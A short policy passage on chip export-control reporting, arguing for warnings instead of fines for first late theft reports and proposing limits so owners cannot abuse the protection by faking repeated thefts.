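Small owners may need help learning the reporting rules before they have a loss to report. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training on export rules has slowed while penalties have risen. An owner who has never heard of the one-day deadline will probably miss it, and may then be afraid to report at all. A warning would make more sense than a fine for a first late report with no sign of diversion.

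Dishonest owners would try to use these protections too. An owner could report a theft every year, keep its access to new chips and send each supposedly stolen batch to the same buyer. To limit this, the registrar could suspend the protection after an owner's first large theft. The owner would regain it by fixing whatever made the theft possible, such as unescorted trucks or a storeroom with a single key holder.
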